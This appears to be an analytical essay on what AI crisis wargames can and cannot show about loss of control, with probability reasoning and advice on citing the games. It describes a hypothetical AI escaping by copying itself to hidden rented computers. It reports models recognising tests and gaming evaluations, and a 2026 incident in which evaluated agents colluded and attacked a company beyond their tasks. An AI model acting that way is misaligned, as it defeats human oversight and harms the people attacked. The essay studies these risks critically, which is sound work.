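Other games seem mainly intended for learning. About 40 people played The Endgame, a live role-playing wargame in Berkeley that prompted one player to write *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day trial in which professors represented governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, during a series of threats such as cyberattacks and a possible biological attack.

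| Program | Runs | Players | Scenario | How AI appears | What determines events | Main finding | Authors' own caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 officials and analysts | AI agents kill 26 people in a cyberattack | Briefings describe it | Scripted second turn | The response depends on who is to blame | The list of needs is not exhaustive, and the scenario changed slightly between runs |
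| RAND, Two Moonshots | 6 | Policymakers and others | China and a US company race to AGI | Briefings describe it | Scripted second turn | Views of AGI's benefits and dangers shape policy advice | The program aims at preparedness, not prediction |
| RAND, Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | An AI-generated virus causes a pandemic | Briefings describe it | Scenario | Surveillance and early warning come first | The program aims at preparedness, not prediction |
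| RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials per run | Criminals misuse a government-backed model | Briefings describe it | Scripted second turn | Governments need agreed thresholds for a crisis | The priorities are those participants identified |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 by 2024 | Usually four teams | Countries and companies compete over AI | Teams develop it | Rules and a game master | Good outcomes almost always require coordination | Facilitators discuss limits of the game and of their study |
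| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027*, and more since | About a dozen in Adler's game | AI rapidly becomes superhuman | A person plays it, and chance sets its values | Players' choices and a facilitator | Outcomes vary widely with the starting conditions | A human player is not a superintelligence |

### What kinds of claims the reports make

Many of the findings, labeled or not, are claims about what is possible. Red Horizon showed that a team can hide a dangerous AI incident from its rivals. In two Robot Insurgency runs, participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy robots that might be infected, since vigilantes could also wreck machines the country needed for recovery. Both results are believable claims about people. Engineers would have to judge the technical claim that an AI could survive a worldwide shutdown on a few computers, using facts such as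 how much hardware a capable model needs.

When a reader proposed alternative strategies, a member of the *AI 2027* team agreed that they were plausible and said that none had come up in the team's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

Most of the useful findings concern gaps, and a single group can find one. All four Robot Insurgency groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one noticed that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks this required. Repeating a game makes it more likely that some group will notice such a problem, a benefit separate from estimating probabilities. If one group in four notices it, a single run has a 25 percent chance of revealing it, four runs have a 68 percent chance (1 − 0.75⁴), and ten have a 94 percent chance.

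Someone still has to check the gaps that participants report. Smith and colleagues write that, according to participants, the United States "had not done the thinking or built the capabilities" for a plan to find infected systems and shut them down. An official's opinion is better evidence than an outside analyst's, but an official may not know about another agency's classified plan. Smith and colleagues usually attribute such claims to participants, which is good practice. But they often write that participants "noted" or "recognized" something, which implies that it is true, when they could write "thought" and leave the question open.

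Other accounts are quicker to draw conclusions about the real world from what players did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one workshop at a symposium in Washington, where participants played American agencies and foreign governments during a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. It concludes that the simulation "made one thing clear": current crisis response models "may not be equipped" for AI-driven threats. The word "may" makes this a claim that a workshop can support. One attendee went further and said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, a claim that could be checked by asking the agencies.

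It is sometimes unclear whether the European summary describes real governments or those in the scenario. Shamir and colleagues write that "national agencies lacked a baseline assessment" of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. This is an important finding if it refers to German, Dutch and French agencies, and those governments can check it. But if it refers to the agencies in the scenario, the designers may have left the assessment out. They also write that international negotiations "were too slow during the crisis", but each group played a single cabinet, so this reflects at most what the scenario or the officials assumed about other countries.

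They write that, without clear triggers for a national crisis, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This causal explanation is reasonable, but officials with agreed thresholds might have spent the same time debating whether the attacks had crossed them. The organizers could test this by giving thresholds to only half of the groups. RAND is considering a similar test. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs may let participants identify the attacker quickly, which would show whether this capability changes their decisions as much as the first groups expected.

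Predd and colleagues also describe the link they found between beliefs and recommendations as causal, writing that certain beliefs "motivated" participants to favor certain policies. But the influence could run the other way, since someone who already wants to confront China may find it convenient to believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others. Changing only what participants read about the advantages of being first would help to separate these explanations.

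The reports contain few frequencies. Smith and colleagues give some simple counts. For example, participants in all four runs called for cooperation with China against a rogue AI. If the groups are independent, the 95 percent interval for the share of similar groups that would do this is about 40 to 100 percent. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they need many more runs to judge which policies are best. But because the second turn is scripted, even many runs wouldn't show whether the recommendations work.

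Intelligence Rising's facilitators say that good outcomes "almost always" require coordination. This also sounds like a frequency, and to check it a reader would need to know how many games ended well and how many of those involved coordination. In the AI Futures exercise, a count of endings would partly reflect the designers' choices, because they set the odds that a dice roll gives the AI dangerous goals.

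Explicit claims about likelihood are rare, and RAND deserves credit for avoiding them. Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and calls the results evidence about how humans reason under uncertainty. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, comes closer to a claim about likelihood. It draws on a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. CIGI calls its findings preliminary, but urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios because of their "increasing plausibility". A day of discussion can make a scenario feel more plausible, as Levine feared, but evidence that it has become more plausible has to come from AI research.

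The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts separately from its exercises. When *AI 2027* appeared, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since updated those estimates. Readers can judge how well the group predicts AI progress by scoring its forecasts, without using the game results.

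## What citing an AI crisis game can support

A briefing may summarize an AI crisis game in a single sentence, such as "exercises have shown that AI could escape human control." Here "could" is ambiguous. Suppose a run of the Rowan game ends with the model copying itself to computers that nobody can find. Someone citing this run might mean that people can imagine such an escape, that the game's rules allow it, or that a real model could do it.

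### Three senses of "possible"

The record of the run is enough to show that somebody imagined the escape, but it should also identify who did. Planners have a new possibility to consider if the players worked out the hiding place themselves, but if the designers scripted it, the run shows only that the designers had the idea before play began.

To show that the rules allow the escape, someone has to check that the umpire followed them and that the equipment worked properly. Rubel uses the term "game artifacts" for defects that corrupt cause and effect in a game. In one of his examples, a faulty display shows an enemy unit far from its true position, and the other side acts on the error. The organizers can't excuse this afterwards as enemy deception or a realistic equipment failure unless the designers had built such events into the game. In a free-form game, saying that the rules allow the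 escape may mean little more than that the umpire found it believable.

A game's rules can allow events that are impossible in the real world or rule out events that are possible. A rule that let Rowan copy itself in one second would allow escapes that no real network could carry. If an umpire misread his notes and placed the rented computers in a country that ignores the government's order, the resulting escape would break the game's rules, but something like it could really happen.

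To show that a real model could escape, someone has to list the steps and find evidence for each. Rowan would have to copy its files out of the laboratory, obtain computers and pay for them, run there unnoticed, and keep running once people started looking for it. Engineers can test these steps on a closed network. They also need to test them together, because renting enough computers to run a large model might get Rowan noticed.

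So far there is little evidence on whether AI models can replicate on their own. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) assessed two studies of this question. One reported positive results, while the other found that models fell short. Neither showed a model keeping copies of itself running without human help against realistic obstacles. It would be fair to say that nobody has shown a model can't do this, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a model can.

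Only engineers can supply the missing evidence for a technical claim like this one. A drill with the real staff may provide enough evidence for a claim about people, such as that a minister's staff would refuse to wake him.

### The chance of getting into the crisis

A game that starts inside a crisis provides no evidence of how likely the crisis is. Let *S* be the scenario and *L* be loss of control. Then

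P(*L*) = P(*S*) × P(*L* given *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*L* given not *S*).

At best, the game helps to estimate P(*L* given *S*), the chance of losing control once the scenario has begun. Suppose, very generously, that the Rowan game is realistic enough that a real model would escape in 75 percent of such crises, as Rowan does. The game's runs would be the same whether the chance of such a crisis in the next five years is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5. But the crisis would add 0.075 percentage points to the probability of losing control in the first case and 15 points, or 200 times as much, in the second.

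Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to play but less likely to occur. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that some model will rent computers without permission in the next five years. If it does, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody will notice for a week, and in that case a 50 percent chance that the only record will be on the rented computers. The chance that all three will happen is 3 percent. The game's 75 percent figure can't be paired with the 20 percent instead, because it came from a game in which all three had happened.

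The second half of the formula covers every other route to losing control, such as people gradually handing over more decisions to AI systems than they can oversee. A game about a sudden crisis leaves this out, so even if every team contained Rowan, the overall risk could still be high.

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the scripted second turn includes loss of control, so P(*L* given *S*) is 1 by design. Smith and colleagues report that participants thought an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. The designers had decided how far the agents spread, so this is a conclusion about the scenario.

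Intelligence Rising fixes less in advance, because the teams develop advanced AI during play. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes the game's starting conditions as resembling a race, so the game can show how players behave in a race but not how likely a race is.

### How far one ending should change an opinion

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the government's plan is too weak to contain a model like Rowan. She then watches a run that ends in loss of control. Because the designers chose a hard scenario, she believes a run would end this way 80 percent of the time if the plan is too weak, and 60 percent of the time if it is sound. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be

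0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.08 / 0.62, or about 13 percent.

The dramatic game should therefore raise her estimate by only about three percentage points, because it would probably have ended badly in either case. She would have learned more if the players had contained Rowan, since her estimate should then have fallen to about 5 percent (0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4)).

If the designers write the ending in advance, it occurs whether the plan is weak or sound, so her estimate should stay at 10 percent (0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1)). The same is true whenever the ending is equally likely in both cases, for instance because an umpire steers every run toward disaster. She may still learn something from the players' reasoning.

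Five independent runs that all ended in loss of control would raise her estimate to about 32 percent. But if all five ended that way because the umpire reused one ruling, they should count as one run, and her estimate should stay at 13 percent.

Since the 80 and 60 percent are guesses, the calculation is mainly useful for showing what would make a game more informative. If a sound plan failed in only 20 percent of runs, the same bad ending would raise her estimate from 10 to about 31 percent. Before play, organizers could ask a few experts how the game would probably end if the plan were sound. If the experts expect the same bad ending even then, nobody should later cite it as evidence against the plan.

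### Acting on a possibility

Many people who run or write about these exercises think governments should prepare without waiting for an estimate of how likely a crisis is. Smith and colleagues built their scenario around loss of control because the risk could be very large, even though nobody knows what form it would take. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* similarly points out that nobody can be certain of the path AI will take.

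This is a good argument when the possible harm is extreme and preparation is cheap. Suppose a list of night telephone numbers and a yearly drill together cost $100,000 a year and would prevent $10 billion of damage in a crisis. They are worth the money if the yearly chance of a crisis is above 1 in 100,000, so an official who puts the chance at 1 in 50 and a colleague who puts it at 1 in 5,000 can both support them. A monitoring center that costs $20 million a year and would prevent the same damage is worth the money only if the chance is above 1 in 500, so the first official would support it and the second would not.

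Even the telephone list therefore depends on a weak claim about likelihood, that the chance is at least 1 in 100,000. Possibility alone isn't enough. Uuk and colleagues warn that societies would exhaust their resources if they tried to reduce every imaginable risk. They propose setting priorities by how severe and plausible each risk is and whether safeguards are available.

A cheap safeguard may also create new dangers. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, participants raised security and civil rights concerns about building shutdown switches into many kinds of products. A criminal who gained control of the switches might cause the outage that officials feared from AI. When either choice could lead to disaster, officials have to compare how likely each disaster is.

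Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a related "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review guided by more than 100 experts. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Drills and telephone lists largely avoid this dilemma because they are easy to change. Requirements that affect how developers build every system, such as the secure-by-design principles Somani and colleagues recommend, are harder to reverse and so need better evidence.

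A game can prompt a decision to prepare, but someone has to take responsibility for that decision. *Wargaming for Innovation* (Rubel, 2019) stresses that the Naval War College's games about relieving the Philippines neither predicted the outcome nor prescribed an alternative. Officers with authority had to decide whether to accept the results.

### What a vivid story does to judgment

A vivid story can make an event seem more likely without providing any evidence that it is, as Levine warned in 1964. This matters even for cheap preparations, because a frightening game may lead an official who began with a telephone list to support a monitoring center.

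Psychologists have tested the effect outside wargaming. Carroll (1978) reported two experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. In the first, he asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that one of the candidates had won. Those who imagined Gerald Ford winning thought a Ford victory was more likely than those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning did. The result is convincing because imagining a victory gave neither group new facts about the election.

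Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) reviewed this and similar research and concluded that merely specifying a future event makes people think it more likely, especially when they imagine or explain the event first. Players in an AI crisis game often do both for hours.

People seem to give an unlikely event more weight when they can easily think of examples. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder defendant who claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. Jurors seemed to give this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Similarly, officials may take an escape through a specific rental company more seriously than an abstract warning about "loss of oversight", even though the specific escape is less likely.

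Players probably can't correct for the effect by thinking about it afterwards. Fischhoff and Beyth found that people generally can't judge how much knowing an outcome has changed their opinions. This is another reason to record players' estimates before a game.

This research supports Levine's worry, but it involved elections and trials, not wargames or AI. It doesn't show how much an experienced official's estimate would change or how long the change would last. A higher estimate might also be more accurate if the official had never seriously considered the danger.

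Intelligence Rising shows how hard it is to tell whether a game has taught people something or affected them as a story would. One of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Its three lead facilitators say that running the game significantly increased their concern about an AI race, especially the chance that it could lead to war. They may have learned something from watching 43 groups of players, or they may have become more worried because they saw similar disasters so often. AI was also improving quickly between 2020 and 2024, when they ran the games, and that alone could have worried them.

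Organizers could separate these explanations by scripting the endings. They would randomly assign groups to a Rowan exercise that ends in escape or one that ends in containment, and ask everyone for a probability before and after. Because the ending is scripted, it would give neither group a good reason to change its estimate. If the first group's estimates rose and the second group's fell, the difference would measure the effect of the story. Until someone runs this test, authors could at least describe a run that ended well in as much detail as one that ended badly.

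### Evidence from tests and real incidents

Tests of AI models are usually better evidence of what AI can do than games are, because a real model takes the actions. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the right property, covered all of it, and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. They concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability. Reading it as "unlikely" is much the same mistake as reading 9 escapes in 12 runs as a 75 percent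 chance of escape.

None of the 19 studies received the top rating for applying outside the laboratory. A study that would earn that rating may be impossible to run responsibly for the most dangerous abilities. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so their sample probably contains too many striking results. Even so, no property scored higher than "weakly plausible".

The review covers only models available by mid-2025, so some of its conclusions may be out of date. For example, it rates situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognize that it is in a test, as "weakly implausible". This fits poorly with Bengio and colleagues' reports of models recognizing tests. Newer models may explain part of the difference.

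Real incidents can settle questions that games and tests leave open. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 joined the attack, and the report describes agents that took part despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks.

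Before July, a game could only have suggested that AI agents might jointly attack a real company without permission, but nobody needs a game to establish this now. One well-documented case should raise anyone's estimate that agents can do this to nearly 100 percent, because it could not have happened if they were unable to. In the earlier example, watching Rowan escape raised the official's estimate only from 10 to 13 percent.

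But the incident shows only that an event like it is possible. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale with three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control is severe but still easy to interrupt, and "strict" loss of control is severe and hard to interrupt. The July incident seems closest to a deviation, since the agents' activity fell sharply within days. A game in which an AI survives a worldwide shutdown is about strict loss of control, and the incident doesn't show that this is possible. The agents also seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, whereas fictional AIs often want power.

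The incident also doesn't show how often such attacks will happen, since that would require counting comparable occasions on which agents stayed within their limits. Its causes also need more study. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the AI evaluation organization where two of the three investigators work, wants future investigations to ask whether particular training caused the behavior and whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That is a reasonable interpretation, but it is also a prediction that the incident alone can't confirm.

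The incident can still improve future games, because designers no longer have to defend a scenario that starts with agents attacking a company. They still have to defend whatever they add, such as agents that take over factories.

### How to word a citation

Most overclaims about games are easy to correct by saying who thought or did what, and what the designers had already decided.

| Overclaim | Corrected form |
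|---|---|
| "RAND's wargames proved that the United States could not stop a rogue AI." | "In four RAND tabletop exercises in 2025, many of the 50 officials and analysts thought the United States lacked the means to respond to a cyberattack by AI agents that, in the script, had already spread worldwide." |
| "Exercises in three countries showed that Europe would lose control of advanced AI." | "In three tabletop exercises, senior German, Dutch and French officials discussed a scripted crisis in which criminals misused a fictional AI model. They gave priority to agreeing in advance on what counts as a national crisis." |
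| "AI escaped human control in 75 percent of government wargames." | "In a game for training duty officers, the AI escaped in 9 of 12 runs. The trainers had made the first order to cut it off fail every time." |

The claim about Europe also gets the subject of the exercises wrong. Shamir and colleagues describe exercises about people misusing an AI model, and these provide little evidence about a model that acts against everyone's instructions.

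A citation should include these facts, or at least point to a report that does:

- **Runs.** How many were there, and did the organizers change anything between them? "Exercises have shown" could refer to one afternoon or to hundreds of runs.
- **Players.** How many took part, and what are their jobs? Officials are better evidence than students of what officials would recommend.
- **Scenario.** When did play start, and what would have happened whatever the players did? Readers need this to tell a result from a premise.
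- **The AI.** Did a script, an umpire, a person or a language model decide what it did? If it was a language model, which version was it, and what were its instructions?
- **Adjudication.** Who or what decided whether the players' actions worked?

Authors who cite several sources should also check whether those sources are independent. Shamir and colleagues based their exercises on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stephen Clare helped write both publications. If an article cites the exercises as confirming the report's account of AI risks, it counts some of the same evidence twice.

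When a claim is about the world, the writer should cite outside evidence alongside the game. For example: "In July 2026, AI agents attacked a company's systems without authorization. In four tabletop exercises the year before, officials and analysts discussed a much larger scripted attack and wanted a faster way to identify who was responsible." The incident supports the claim about what AI agents can do, so the exercises only have to support the claim about what people would want to know.
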